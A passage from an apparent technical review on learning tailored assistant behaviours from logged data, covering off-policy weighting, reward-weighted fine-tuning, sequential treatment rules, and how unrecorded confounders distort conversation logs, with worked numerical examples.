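One option is to leave the language model unchanged and use a few settings around it as the treatments. In the health coach that Ozolcer and Bae studied, tools could be on or off and the style could be concise or detailed. An operator could also vary whether the assistant asks a clarifying question before answering, or whether it uses its memory of earlier conversations.

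The menu can also consist of prompts, meaning instructions that the operator adds to a request. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, prefer choosing among prompts to retraining the model, partly because retraining can make the model less safe. A policy that only picks prompts is also small and takes little compute to train, and a company can use it with a model it can access only through a provider's interface.

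In their notation, R(explanation) is the outcome of choosing the menu item "worked explanation". The prompt for that item can lead the model to write many different sentences, and the user responds to the one it writes, so the mean of R(explanation) is an average over all the explanations the model might write. That average depends on the model. If the provider replaces the model, "worked explanation" refers to different texts, and outcomes logged before the change may no longer apply.

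With a short menu, each behaviour recurs thousands of times in a large log, and OWL works as it does in medicine.

### Whole replies

The other option is to treat the whole text of a reply as the treatment. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. The probability of a reply is the product of these probabilities, as *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) sets out for a tutoring model:

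p(reply | context) = Π p(token n | context, tokens 1 to n − 1)

Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of 0.9. The propensity of the reply is 0.9^200, about 7 × 10^(−10), so the model would write it again about once in 1.4 billion attempts at the same request. An operator who stores the token probabilities knows this propensity exactly, but it is of little use because, unless it copies the log, a rule that names one reply for each context will match almost no logged replies. The rule's estimated value is then usually zero, and a single match adds that reply's outcome multiplied by 1.4 billion.

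A new model that spreads probability over many replies does somewhat better. Each logged outcome is then weighted by the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But small differences between the models at each token multiply too. If the new model makes each of a reply's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and if it makes each 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

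*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes the same problem in recommender systems. When there are very many actions, the log rarely or never contains some of them, so outcome models have to extrapolate and inverse propensity weights become very noisy. Aouali also found that the usual objectives become hard to optimize, however good the estimates are, and that simpler objectives based on weighted log-likelihoods did better on datasets with up to a million actions. Text allows far more actions than that, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible replies of only two tokens.

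### Pooling similar sentences

Kiyohara and colleagues combine the two options. Their policy chooses from a set of prompts, but their weights depend on the sentences that the prompts produce. Slides for the conference version, *An Off-Policy Learning Approach for Steering Sentence Generation towards Personalization* (2025), use the film *WALL-E* as an example. Someone who loves science fiction might see a line about a robot that starts a cosmic revolution, while someone who loves romance might see one about a lonely robot that discovers connection.

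If the menu has a thousand prompts, each is rare in the log, but several may lead to almost the same sentence. The method treats sentences near each other as one group. For a logged sentence s, the weight is

π(near s | x) / π₀(near s | x)

where π is the new prompt policy, π₀ is the logging policy, and each probability adds up all the prompts that could have led to a sentence near s. Closer sentences count for more.

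Suppose the prompts "funny" and "joyful" produce nearly the same sentences, and no other prompt produces similar ones. The logging policy used "funny" for 1% of users and "joyful" for 19%, and the new policy would always use "funny". Ordinary weighting uses only the users who got "funny" and counts each of them 100 times. Pooling the two prompts makes 20% of the log usable, and each of those users counts five times. In a log of 50,000 users, the pooled estimate uses data from 10,000 people instead of 500.

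Pooling records from similar sentences biases the estimate. If "funny" sentences get clicks from 50% of users and "joyful" ones from 40%, the pooled estimate for "funny" is 40.5% when "joyful" records outnumber "funny" ones by 19 to 1. A smaller neighbourhood of similar sentences reduces this bias but gives up some of the extra data. The analyst sets the neighbourhood's size with a number called the bandwidth.

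In simulations with 1,000 prompts, Kiyohara and colleagues found that their method did better with 500 records than other methods did with 8,000. They also tested it on film descriptions written by Mistral-7B, an open language model, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged records. Its average improvement over descriptions written without an added prompt was about five times that of the other methods. However, the clicks came from a simulator trained on film ratings, so the experiment tests the statistical method but doesn't show whether real readers would respond the same way.

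The method also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Kiyohara and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. A poor match does little harm in film descriptions, but in a health coach's advice, "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" might count as similar. The analyst would then use the outcome of one in place of the outcome of the other.

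### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, train a language model on whole conversations without any pooling. Fine-tuning means training a model further on example texts. Their method, ReFit, gives each conversation a weight equal to its reward r and maximizes the average of

r × Σ log π(reply at turn t | everything before it)

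ReFit looks a lot like OWL, since both methods predict the logged behaviour and give good outcomes more weight. OWL usually uses the hinge loss where ReFit uses the logarithm, but this difference is minor. The important difference is that OWL weights each example by R/p, where p is the logging probability, while ReFit weights it by r alone.

Mukherjee and colleagues do start from the inverse propensity identity, which contains the ratio u = π/π₀. They then replace u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u, and get a lower bound on the value of the new policy:

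V(π) ≥ E₀[ r (1 + log π − log π₀) ]

E₀ is an average over the log. The term with log π₀ does not depend on the new policy, so training can ignore it. The bound equals the true value when the new policy is the logging policy. If rewards are not negative, any policy that raises the bound above that value is therefore better than the logging policy, though it may still be far from the best policy.

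In the reversed novice log, 200 novices got explanations and 120 liked them, while 800 got short answers and 320 liked them. If q is the share of novices who should get explanations, ReFit maximizes 120 log q + 320 log(1 − q), which gives q = 120/440, or 27%. The logging policy gave explanations to 20%, so the expected thumbs-up rate rises from 44% to 45.5%. Giving every novice explanations would raise it to 60%, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because short answers have a probability of zero. With OWL's weights, the learned policy for this log gives explanations, but with ReFit's weights short answers are still more probable.

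The operator can improve the policy by repeatedly deploying it, collecting a new log and fitting again, which isn't possible with a single old log. Each round multiplies the odds that a novice gets an explanation by 1.5, because explanations succeed 1.5 times as often. After four rounds, most novices get explanations.

Like OWL, ReFit is sensitive to a constant added to every reward. If a missing thumbs-up counts as 3 and a thumbs-up as 4, q falls from 27% to 21%, almost the logging policy's 20%. A second version, SWiFt, subtracts from each reward the average for several replies to the same question, much as residual weighting subtracts a predicted outcome, and then divides by the standard deviation of those replies' rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues could do this because they had the model attempt each question three times, but a log of real users normally has one reply per question. The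 subtraction also produces negative rewards, for which the lower bound no longer holds.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions, each in two modes. A scripted user posed the problem, encouraged the model to think harder and asked for a final answer, and GPT-4o graded the conversation. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 experiments. On a set of database questions, it raised accuracy from 20% to 65% in the mode with written reasoning, but GPT-4o's overall score, which was the reward in training, fell from 5.65 to 4.87 out of 10. The method is practical, but these results, which involved no real users, don't show that it finds the behaviour with the best outcome.

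### Traits that a behaviour can change

*Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation* specifies that a treatment rule in medicine uses baseline covariates, which are characteristics recorded before treatment begins. The same restriction should apply to assistants. A characteristic can be used to define subgroups if the choice of behaviour could not have changed it, which in practice means that its value must be recorded before the behaviour occurs.

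An operator working from conversation logs can easily mistake a response to the assistant for a trait of the user, because much of what the operator knows about users comes from how they responded. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 users gets an explanation or a short answer. Each behaviour pleases 60% of the users who get it, and neither suits one kind of user better than another, so there is nothing to gain from tailoring. The log doesn't record expertise, so the operator labels everyone who asks a follow-up question a novice and everyone else an expert.

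Short answers provoke follow-up questions, especially when they fail. After a short answer, 160 of the 200 dissatisfied users ask one, and so do 30 of the 300 satisfied users. After an explanation, one user in five asks a follow-up question, satisfied or not. The log then looks like this:

| Label | Behaviour | Users | Thumbs-up | Rate | Thumbs-up after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novice" | Explanation | 100 | 60 | 60% | 120 |
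| "Novice" | Short answer | 190 | 30 | 16% | 60 |
| "Expert" | Explanation | 400 | 240 | 60% | 480 |
| "Expert" | Short answer | 310 | 270 | 87% | 540 |

OWL would choose explanations for "novices" and short answers for "experts", with an estimated value of (120 + 540)/1,000, or 66%. Every rule here, including this one, has a true value of 60%. An operator who estimated the propensities within each label, instead of using the known 0.5, would get an even more misleading estimate of 79%.

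Choosing the behaviour by coin toss does not prevent this error, because the label comes after the toss. Most "novices" who got a short answer are people it didn't help, while most of the people who were satisfied with it are labelled "experts". Within each label, the behaviour a user got is therefore related to how well it would work for them, even though the two are unrelated across all users. More data would not correct this and would make the operator more confident in the wrong rule.

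The remedy is to use information from before the reply, such as the wording of the user's first message. Ozolcer and Bae used a survey to help group their users by health literacy and confidence. Survey answers are suitable if users give them before the assistant responds. Stored profiles need more care because a system may keep only the latest version. Attaching today's profiles to last month's conversations would then bring the problem back.

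A follow-up question from last week can be used to choose today's behaviour, since today's behaviour cannot change it. But last week's behaviour may have caused the question. One user labelled a "novice" may have asked because the answer was too short, and another despite a full explanation. A rule that uses such a label should also take the assistant's earlier behaviours as input, which leads to methods designed for sequences of treatments.

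### Conversations as dynamic treatment regimes

Doctors who treat a chronic disease revise the treatment as the patient's condition changes. Statisticians call a plan for doing this a dynamic treatment regime. It is a sequence of rules, one for each decision, and each rule takes the patient's history so far and returns the next treatment. In Wang and Tom's notation, the history before decision j is

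H_j = (L₁, A₁, L₂, A₂, …, L_j)

where L₁ holds the baseline characteristics, A₁ is the first treatment, and L₂ is what the doctor observed after it. The baseline has only one version, but L₂ has a potential version for each possible first treatment, just as an outcome does.

For an assistant, the history is the conversation up to the user's latest message. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses this history as the state for a router that picks a language model at every turn. Each reply influences what the user writes next, so a router that maximizes the immediate reward can do badly over the whole conversation. Maximizing each turn's reward separately is safe only if later messages do not depend on what came before.

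Earlier messages also confound the comparison of later replies. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025), in *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, give the example of a psychiatrist and a language model taking turns drafting an intervention. The model's edits may seem effective only because they followed good drafts. An analyst therefore has to compare edits that follow similar histories, and within each history the logging policy's choice must be unrelated to the potential outcomes.

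Suppose an assistant either asks a clarifying question or answers directly at the first turn, then gives either an explanation or a short answer at the second. It chooses by coin toss both times, and each of 800 users rates the conversation at the end.

| First turn | Second turn | Users | Thumbs-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Explanation | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Clarifying question | Short answer | 200 | 40 | 20% |
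| Direct answer | Explanation | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Direct answer | Short answer | 200 | 120 | 60% |

If an operator applied ordinary OWL to the first turn alone, clarifying questions would score lower, at 50% against 57.5%. Users dislike being asked for details that the assistant then ignores, and this happened to half of those who got a clarifying question.

Backward OWL starts with the last turn, where it applies ordinary OWL and treats the whole history as the user's characteristics. It learns to give an explanation after a clarifying question and a short answer after a direct answer. For the first turn, it keeps only the 400 users whose second behaviour agreed with this rule. Each has a propensity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and so counts four times. Clarifying questions have a total weight of 160 × 4 = 640 and direct answers 120 × 4 = 480, so the method now chooses the clarifying question.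 The complete regime has an estimated value of 640/800, or 80%.

With more turns, the method continues backwards in the same way. At turn j, the weight of a user's outcome is

R × Π_{k>j} 1(A_k = d_k(H_k)) / Π_{k≥j} p(A_k|H_k)

The first product is 1 if all later behaviours agree with the rules already learned and 0 otherwise. The second multiplies the propensities from turn j to the end. Each step back therefore discards more users and gives the rest larger weights, which limits the length of conversation the method can handle.

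Q-learning also works backwards but keeps every user. At each earlier turn, it replaces the recorded outcome with the one its model predicts under the best later behaviour, so errors in the model carry over from turn to turn. Wang and Tom simulated HIV treatment with 1,000 patients and two decisions, where the best rule was to treat below an immune cell count of 250 at the first decision and 360 at the second. Q-learning with a wrong model set the thresholds at 199 and 319 on average, but still made both decisions correctly for 92% of patients. A method that maximizes the weighted value directly came closer, at 260 and 390, but its thresholds varied about five times as much from one simulated trial to the next.

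Zhang, Wang and Dhillon apply backward Q-learning to whole texts. They search for an embedding with a high predicted outcome and then turn it back into words. In their mental health task, ChatGPT wrote the interventions, half of them deliberately ineffective, and the outcome was the number of effective ones. The experiment shows that the method can rewrite bad advice as good advice, but it provides no evidence about effects on patients.

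Conversations also don't fit the clinical framework perfectly. Wang and Tom assume that everyone faces the same number of decisions at common times and that nobody drops out, but users leave whenever they like, often because of what the assistant has just done. An analysis of the third turn that includes only users who reached it therefore has the same defect as the "novice" label. An operator can avoid this by counting an early departure as an outcome, but must then decide whether the user gave up or got what she needed.

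### The treatment problem and the chat problem

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that being good at conversation does not make a system good at choosing treatments. He writes the two problems in the same form. A doctor sees a patient's characteristics and chooses the treatment that maximizes the patient's utility, which covers health, side effects and how much the patient minds them. A chatbot takes a question and chooses the answer that maximizes the user's satisfaction. The inverse propensity formula applies to both. The table adds an intermediate case, an assistant that chooses from a set of behaviours.

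| | Treatment problem | Chat problem | Menu of behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Patient's characteristics | Question | User's traits and history |
| Choice | Treatment | Text of an answer | One of a few behaviours |
| Goal | Patient's utility | User's satisfaction | Whatever outcome the operator records |
| Does the same option recur? | Yes | Almost never | Yes |

Language models are first trained to imitate human text, and Weisenthal argues that imitation alone cannot maximize utility because it ignores outcomes. He imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A perfect imitator would prescribe the same way, whether or not the statins prevented any heart attacks. Likewise, an assistant that imitated the reversed log would give explanations to 20% of novices, regardless of how well the explanations worked.

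Weisenthal acknowledges that imitation can still do well when the people imitated chose well. A perfect imitator of the original log would match the logging policy's 61%, but it could not find the best rule, which scores four points higher.

Developers therefore add a second stage of training that rewards satisfaction, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. Weisenthal objects that satisfaction is still the wrong goal for a medical decision. A chatbot shaped by the preferences of users who favoured diet and exercise would tend to recommend these over statins, although users' preferences don't affect how well statins work. This is a strong objection to using a general chatbot as a doctor, but it applies less to an operator with a menu, who can record a different outcome and learn a rule for it.

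The analogy with medicine is also limited, although both use the same formula. The stakes are usually lower in chat, which makes experiments much easier, so an assistant's operator can often randomize behaviours where a hospital could not randomize treatments. But Weisenthal points out that patients will detect a bad treatment rule because it harms them, whereas a chatbot's errors are often harmless and may go unnoticed. An operator could therefore use a bad tailored rule for a long time without finding out.

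Unlike a surgical patient, a user can also replace the treatment within seconds, for example by asking for a longer answer after a short one. The log entry "short answer" then describes only what the assistant tried first, much as a trial records the drug a patient was assigned even if she stopped taking it. A rule learned from such a log therefore chooses only the first attempt, and its estimated value depends on how readily users ask for another.

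## When logged probabilities remove confounding, and when they do not

Hospital records leave out much of what doctors considered when choosing a treatment. But software chooses most of an assistant's behaviours, and engineers can list everything it read before each choice. If the software also stored the probability of each choice, the log can be free of confounding even when the choices were far from random. Whether a real log is free of confounding depends on engineering details that are easy to overlook.

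### The argument and its premises

An algorithm decides from inputs that an analyst can also observe, sometimes with the help of a random draw. Among people with the same inputs, its decisions therefore have nothing to do with the potential outcomes. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, use this fact to treat many kinds of algorithmic decision, from school places to online prices, as natural experiments. For an assistant, the argument has four premises:

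1. The system chose the behaviour, and the user did not.
2. The system used only recorded inputs and a random draw unrelated to anything else about the user or the conversation.
3. The stored probability is the one the system applied.
4. The user received the behaviour that the system drew.

Let C be everything the system read and S the user's subgroup, such as novice or expert. For any one user, only the draw of the behaviour is random, and it matches rule d's choice with probability p(d(S)|C). This probability cancels with the weight, as in the proof of the identity, so the user's average contribution is R(d(S)), their outcome under the rule. This holds even if the system heavily favours explanations for users who are struggling, as long as every behaviour the rule might pick has some chance of being drawn. If an operator deletes conversations for privacy but keeps the probabilities, the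 weights are still correct.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service built around this idea. It records the context, the action and the action's probability at the moment of decision, and adds the reward later. On the MSN homepage, the service picked a news story at random 33% of the time and otherwise followed its current best policy. With two behaviours, the same scheme would give the favoured one a probability of 0.835 and the other 0.165. A busy site can randomize and store probabilities in this way and still get good results. In a two-week experiment, clicks on one part of the MSN homepage rose by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering.

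### How the premises fail

Many assistants let users pick a model or a slower mode from a menu. When a user picks, the system has no assignment probability to store. Recording the pick does not help, because among users who picked the slow mode, that mode has a probability of 1 and the fast one 0. If the analyst estimates propensities from other traits instead, the users' reasons for picking can still confound the comparison, as with the readers who chose a concise model because they liked concise prose. For such logs, Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining a small randomized experiment with replays of each model on stored prompts, and using the log only to make the estimates more precise.

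Recorded inputs can also change after the decision. Agarwal and colleagues have seen systems store a reference to a database entry that another process later updates. An analyst who recomputes the propensity from the updated entry gets the wrong value. Storing the probability at the time of the decision prevents this error in the weights, although the user's subgroup label may still be out of date.

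When a language model chooses how to respond, its choice depends on the whole conversation, which a few labels cannot replace. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted about 47,000 turns of conversation with three chatbots by the user's state, such as distress or help-seeking, and by the kind of reply. Over four weeks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. Exploratory comparisons suggest that it also asked fewer of users with high psychological risk. Suppose an operator wants to know whether follow-up questions help, but keeps only the topic of each conversation. The users who got fewer questions were more often in distress, which may also affect how they rate a conversation.

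The random draw can also introduce confounding. Microsoft's service seeds its random number generator with a key for the interaction and the name of the application, so that two applications do not make matching draws. If an assistant used the same seed to choose both length and tone, everyone who got an explanation might also get the friendlier tone. An analysis of the log would then attribute the effect of the tone to the explanations.

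A log can record one choice but store the probability of another. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, which can override the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a typical system then records the editors' story but stores the probability of the algorithm's choice. An assistant's operator could make the same mistake by forcing short answers during heavy traffic while still logging their usual probability, say 0.2. Each forced answer would then count five times when it should count once.

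Large systems often change the chosen action before it reaches the user. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes how advertising systems like Meta's apply auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules after a model has ranked the ads. The log records too little about these steps to calculate the probability that a user would see a given ad. The paper's method therefore uses a model to predict outcomes, and gives more weight in training to the ads that the candidate policies would show. On production traffic, this weighting improved the choice among candidates. But the method assumes that people with the same recorded features would respond to an ad in the same way under any policy. This is again the assumption of no unrecorded confounder, which stored probabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

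An assistant that falls back on another behaviour has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of 1,000 users either an explanation or a short answer, and half of the users have hard questions. Each behaviour pleases 80% of users with easy questions and 40% of users with hard ones, so neither is better. Explanations of hard questions sometimes take too long to write, and the system then sends a short answer instead. This happens to 200 of the 250 users with hard questions who were assigned an explanation.

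| Method | Explanation | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Raw rate by behaviour received | 73% | 54% |
| Behaviour received, weighted with the stored 0.5 | 44% | 76% |
| Raw rate by behaviour drawn | 60% | 60% |

Explanations look better in the raw rates, but they mostly went to users with easy questions. After weighting, short answers look better, because 700 users received one when the stored probability implies 500. An operator who logs both the draw and the behaviour each user received can compare users by draw. This comparison shows what happens when the system tries to send an explanation under the present time limit.

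An analyst can use the draw as an instrumental variable to learn about the behaviour itself. Narita and Yata used this method to study US relief money for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed formula determined which hospitals were eligible, but the amounts they received varied. In a simple regression, each extra million dollars was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in a hospital. When the researchers used eligibility as the instrument and adjusted for the formula, their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients. They concluded that the money had little or no effect on such measures of hospital activity.

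Even when all four premises hold, the log has to record outcomes the same way for every behaviour. Explanations take longer to read, so a log that stops recording after one minute would miss more of their thumbs-up ratings. Microsoft's service waits equally long for every action, ten minutes for MSN, and can count a missing response as zero.

### Four kinds of log

These failures don't all do the same damage. The table sorts logs by how the system or the user chose the behaviour.

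| Kind of log | Propensity | Confounding | What an operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with stored probabilities | Known, between 0 and 1 | None | The value of any rule over the randomized behaviours |
| Fixed rule on stored inputs | 0 or 1 | None | Effects close to the rule's thresholds |
| Rule on inputs not kept, no stored probabilities | Unknown | Likely | Values only if the remaining records capture what mattered in the lost inputs |
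| User's choice | No system probability exists | Likely | Values only if the recorded traits capture the users' reasons |

A randomized log can serve for many rules at once. If every action has a probability of at least ε, Agarwal and colleagues bound the error for K rules on N records by a multiple of

√( log(K/δ) / (εN) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Because K appears only inside a logarithm, they can say that testing a billion policies needs about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests, which try each policy on its own share of users.

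Even when the assistant's behaviour is randomized, users still choose their own questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' objectives can influence both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer. A rule that gives short answers to coding questions may work in the log because experienced programmers wrote most of those questions. If novices start asking them, the rule can fail even though the logged behaviour was randomized.

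When a fixed rule chooses the behaviour, the log lacks comparisons between behaviours for similar questions. Suppose an assistant gives an explanation whenever a question's difficulty score exceeds 0.7, and a short answer otherwise. Nothing unrecorded affects the choice, but no question with a score of 0.9 gets a short answer. Narita and Yata compare cases on either side of such a threshold, here questions that scored 0.69 and 0.71, so the estimated effect applies only to questions with scores near 0.7.

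*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding for model routers. The engineers of a particular router can largely answer this for that router. If it reads only the prompt and the operator keeps the prompt, the log contains everything that could have influenced the choice. The question remains open for logs of users' own choices and for routers whose inputs nobody kept.

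Real logs often mix these kinds. An operator might randomize 5% of requests, apply a fixed rule to the rest and let users override both. The log must then record who or what made each choice. The operator can exclude users who picked a mode before the system chose anything, and still learn about the remaining users. Excluding users who switched after seeing a reply can bias the results, because the reply may have caused the switch.

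### Coarse rules, full weights and one log with two truths

An operator can validly use a simple rule that depends only on whether a user is a novice or an expert, even if the logging policy read much more. In the argument above, the weights depend on C and the rule depends on S, and S can leave out most of C. S can even include a trait that the system never read, such as a survey answer from before the conversation. But the propensity must still be conditional on everything the system read.

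Suppose the experts in the original log had 320 hard tasks and 680 easy ones, and the logging policy took difficulty into account.

| Experts' task | Behaviour | Number served | Thumbs-up | Rate | Propensity | Thumbs-up after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Explanation | 160 | 64 | 40% | 1/2 | 128 |
| Hard | Short answer | 160 | 48 | 30% | 1/2 | 96 |
| Easy | Explanation | 40 | 36 | 90% | 1/17 | 612 |
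| Easy | Short answer | 640 | 512 | 80% | 16/17 | 544 |

Explanations do better on both kinds of task. If all 1,000 experts received them, 128 + 612 = 740 would give a thumbs-up, or 74%, compared with 64% for short answers. A rule that uses only the user's expertise should therefore give experts explanations.

Suppose the analyst estimates the propensity again from expertise alone. Of the 1,000 experts, 200 got explanations and 800 got short answers, so the propensities become 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted rates are 50% for explanations and 70% for short answers, so the rule chooses short answers. A thumbs-up for explaining a hard task now counts 5 times instead of twice, and one for explaining an easy task counts 5 times instead of 17. The resulting error in the rate for explanations is (64 × 3 − 36 × 12)/1,000, or −24 percentage points.

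If the log has no column for difficulty and no stored probabilities, the operator cannot avoid this error. Adding up the rows gives 200 explanations with 100 thumbs-up and 800 short answers with 560, the same as the experts' rows in the original log. Two logging policies fit these numbers. The policy may have given each expert an explanation with probability 0.2, regardless of the task, in which case short answers are better, by 70% to 50%. Or it may have chosen by difficulty, as in the table, in which case explanations are better, by 74% to 64%. A log a thousand times larger would have the same proportions and fit both policies equally well.

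In either case, outcome weighted learning would choose explanations for novices and short answers for experts, and would estimate this rule's value at 65%. If the second truth holds for experts and the novices' figures are right, the rule's actual value is 62%, and giving everyone explanations would achieve 67%. Storing each user's probability of getting an explanation would show which truth holds. Under the first, all 200 experts who got explanations would have a stored probability of 0.2, while under the second, 160 of them would have 0.5 and 40 would have about 0.06.

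Standard checks on a log do not detect the problem. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that if an analyst estimates propensities by counting actions and ignores the confounders, the weights still average 1 for every policy. In the example, the weights of the 200 experts with a weight of 5 add up to 1,000, as they should, and so do those of the 800 with a weight of 1.25. Another common check compares the propensities with how often each action occurs in the log, and these agree here by definition.

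Jeunen and London also show that a good logging policy can make confounding worse. In their example, a niche item always pleases a minority of users and never pleases the rest, while a popular item pleases 70% of everyone. Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the logging policy gives 10% of users the wrong item for them. If the log doesn't record each user's type, weighting gives an estimate that the niche item would please 86% of all users, when it would actually please 40%. The estimate for the popular item is correct at 70%, so the analyst wrongly picks the niche item. This error persists until the logging policy mismatches more than about 22% of users. As the policy gets better at matching, more of the niche item's results come from people who were certain to like it.

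### Confounding in recommender systems

Recommender systems should be able to avoid confounding, since the operator's own software makes every recommendation from data the operator holds. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) accept this in principle, but argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that ordinary engineering practice brings confounding back, because teams train new models without some of the inputs that older models used.

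They illustrate this with an example. At first the system recommends at random. The team fits a model of clicks that uses one feature of the user, x₁, and deploys it on Day 1. On Day 2 a model that also uses a second feature, x₂, does better, but the team decides that x₂ is not worth the engineering cost, so it fits a model with x₁ alone to the Day 2 log and deploys it on Day 3. The same procedure worked before, when no recommendation depended on x₂. In the Day 2 log, however, x₂ affected both the recommendations and the clicks, so the new model prefers the wrong items for some users. This is like dropping the task difficulty column from the experts' table after a day on which the assistant used it.

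In a simulation with 400,000 samples and ten possible recommendations, the click rate fell on Day 3 and recovered on Day 4, because the model was then trained on recommendations made without x₂. But if both versions in an A/B test learn from a shared log, the version without x₂ keeps learning from recommendations that the other version based on x₂, and its click rate stays lower for as long as the test runs. The test therefore makes the version without x₂ look worse than it would be on its own. Separate logs remove this bias but leave each version with less data.

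Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. Merkov and colleagues consider one model that predicts clicks and another that predicts sales after a click, each with its own features. The two models together determine the recommendations, so each model's training data depends on features that only the other uses. In an assistant, one model might control whether to search the web and another how long the answer should be. For two such decisions, the researchers propose fitting one outcome model with all the features, which again keeps the adjustment detailed, and then looking for the best policy among those simple enough to deploy.

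Merkov and colleagues use simulations to show how the mechanism works. The practices behind it are surely common, but they do not measure how much any real system loses. Their argument mainly concerns models of clicks, and they acknowledge that propensity methods avoid the problem. Outcome weighted learning avoids it only if the propensities come from the policy that was running at the time, with all of its inputs. An analyst who estimates them later from the features still in use repeats the Day 3 mistake.

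### Logging the reply that the user did not see

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the reply a user receives is partly random too, as in a small experiment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, July 2026) describes a way to use this randomness. The operator logs at least one reply that the user could have received but did not, along with its probability relative to the reply the user saw. In the simplest version, the system drafts two replies to the same message and chooses which to send by coin toss.

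The analyst keeps the cases in which one draft was an explanation and the other a short answer. Because the coin toss had nothing to do with the user, the people who saw the explanation are comparable with those who saw the short answer. The difference in their average outcomes estimates the effect of sending the explanation instead of the short answer when the system has written both. This holds even if something unrecorded influenced which drafts the system wrote. If the system picks between the drafts with known but unequal probabilities, the analyst weights the cases to correct for the difference.

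The method works on the experts' log even without a column for difficulty. Suppose each draft is an explanation with probability 1/2 for a hard task and 1/17 for an easy one. Then about 235 of the 1,000 experts have one draft that is an explanation and one that is a short answer, 160 with hard tasks and 75 with easy ones. In this group, explanations get a thumbs-up from 56% and short answers from 46%. The difference is the true 10-point advantage, although the raw rates for all experts are 50% for explanations and 70% for short answers.

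The unsent drafts also provide a check for hidden selection, because a reply that the user never saw cannot affect her rating. In the example, however, experts who saw a short answer gave a thumbs-up in 46% of cases when the other draft was an explanation and in 74% when it was another short answer. The gap exists because an explanation among the drafts is a sign that the task is hard. An operator who saw this gap would have reason to suspect that something missing from the log is related to both the behaviour and the outcome.

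Athey and colleagues compared their within-pair method with regression in a linear model of loan appeals, where a recommender picks pitches to suit each reader. As the recommender relied more on a trait that the analyst could not observe, the regression estimate moved further from the true effect, even with all the observed traits included, while the within-pair estimate did not change.

Their method estimates something narrower than the value of a rule. If a model's explanations tend to be warmer than its short answers, the estimated effect includes the effect of warmth. The pairs that differ also may not represent all users. Easy tasks make up 68% of the experts' tasks but only 32% of the useful pairs. If explanations helped by 10 points on hard tasks and hurt by 10 points on easy ones, the average gain across the pairs would be 3.6 points, but giving explanations to all experts would cause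 an average loss of 3.6 points.

An operator can instead weight all users by recovering the propensities afterwards. Athey and colleagues propose rerunning the model on the same stored input until the kind of reply the user received comes up r times. If this takes T attempts, T/r is on average exactly 1/p, the weight in the identity, where p is the probability of that kind of reply. The analyst needs only the probability that the model gives an explanation, in any wording, which is far larger than the probability of one exact text. With r = 5, getting five explanations of an easy task would take 85 attempts on average, so Athey and colleagues suggest leaving out users for whom one kind of reply was very improbable.

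The replays must use the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as the original conversation. To test this, an analyst can check that among users whose replays are explanations 20% of the time, about 20% originally received an explanation. So far, the method is supported by theorems and the linear model, but not by outcomes from an assistant's users. The method also requires access to old models. Providers have kept many of them available but have withdrawn others, and an operator who stored no probabilities for a withdrawn model can no longer recover them by replay.

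## Learning a rule when an unrecorded cause remains

When users picked the behaviour themselves, or nobody kept the router's inputs, a hidden cause (an unrecorded confounder) may distort the log. Operators can still learn a rule from such a log if they also have an outside source of variation in behaviour, a limit on how strong the hidden cause could be, indirect measurements of it, or a small randomized experiment.

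### Instrumental variables

Instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing the treatment, sometimes arise by chance. For example, parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, so economists have used the sexes of the first two to study how a third child affects a mother's employment. *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity* (Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2019) analysed this case with a version of OWL that uses an instrument.

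Suppose an assistant's users can switch between explanations and short answers, and a coin toss decides which setting they start with. Let Z be 1 if the default is explanations and −1 if it is short answers, while A is still the behaviour the user received. Instrumental variable OWL (IV-OWL) gives each user the weight

A Z R / ( δ(X) f(Z|X) )

and minimizes the average weight of the users whose behaviour the rule gets wrong. Here f(Z|X) is the probability of the user's default, and δ(X) = P(A = 1 | Z = 1, X) − P(A = 1 | Z = −1, X) is the effect of the default on the share of users who get explanations. The weight does not contain the behaviour's own propensity, which the operator doesn't know.

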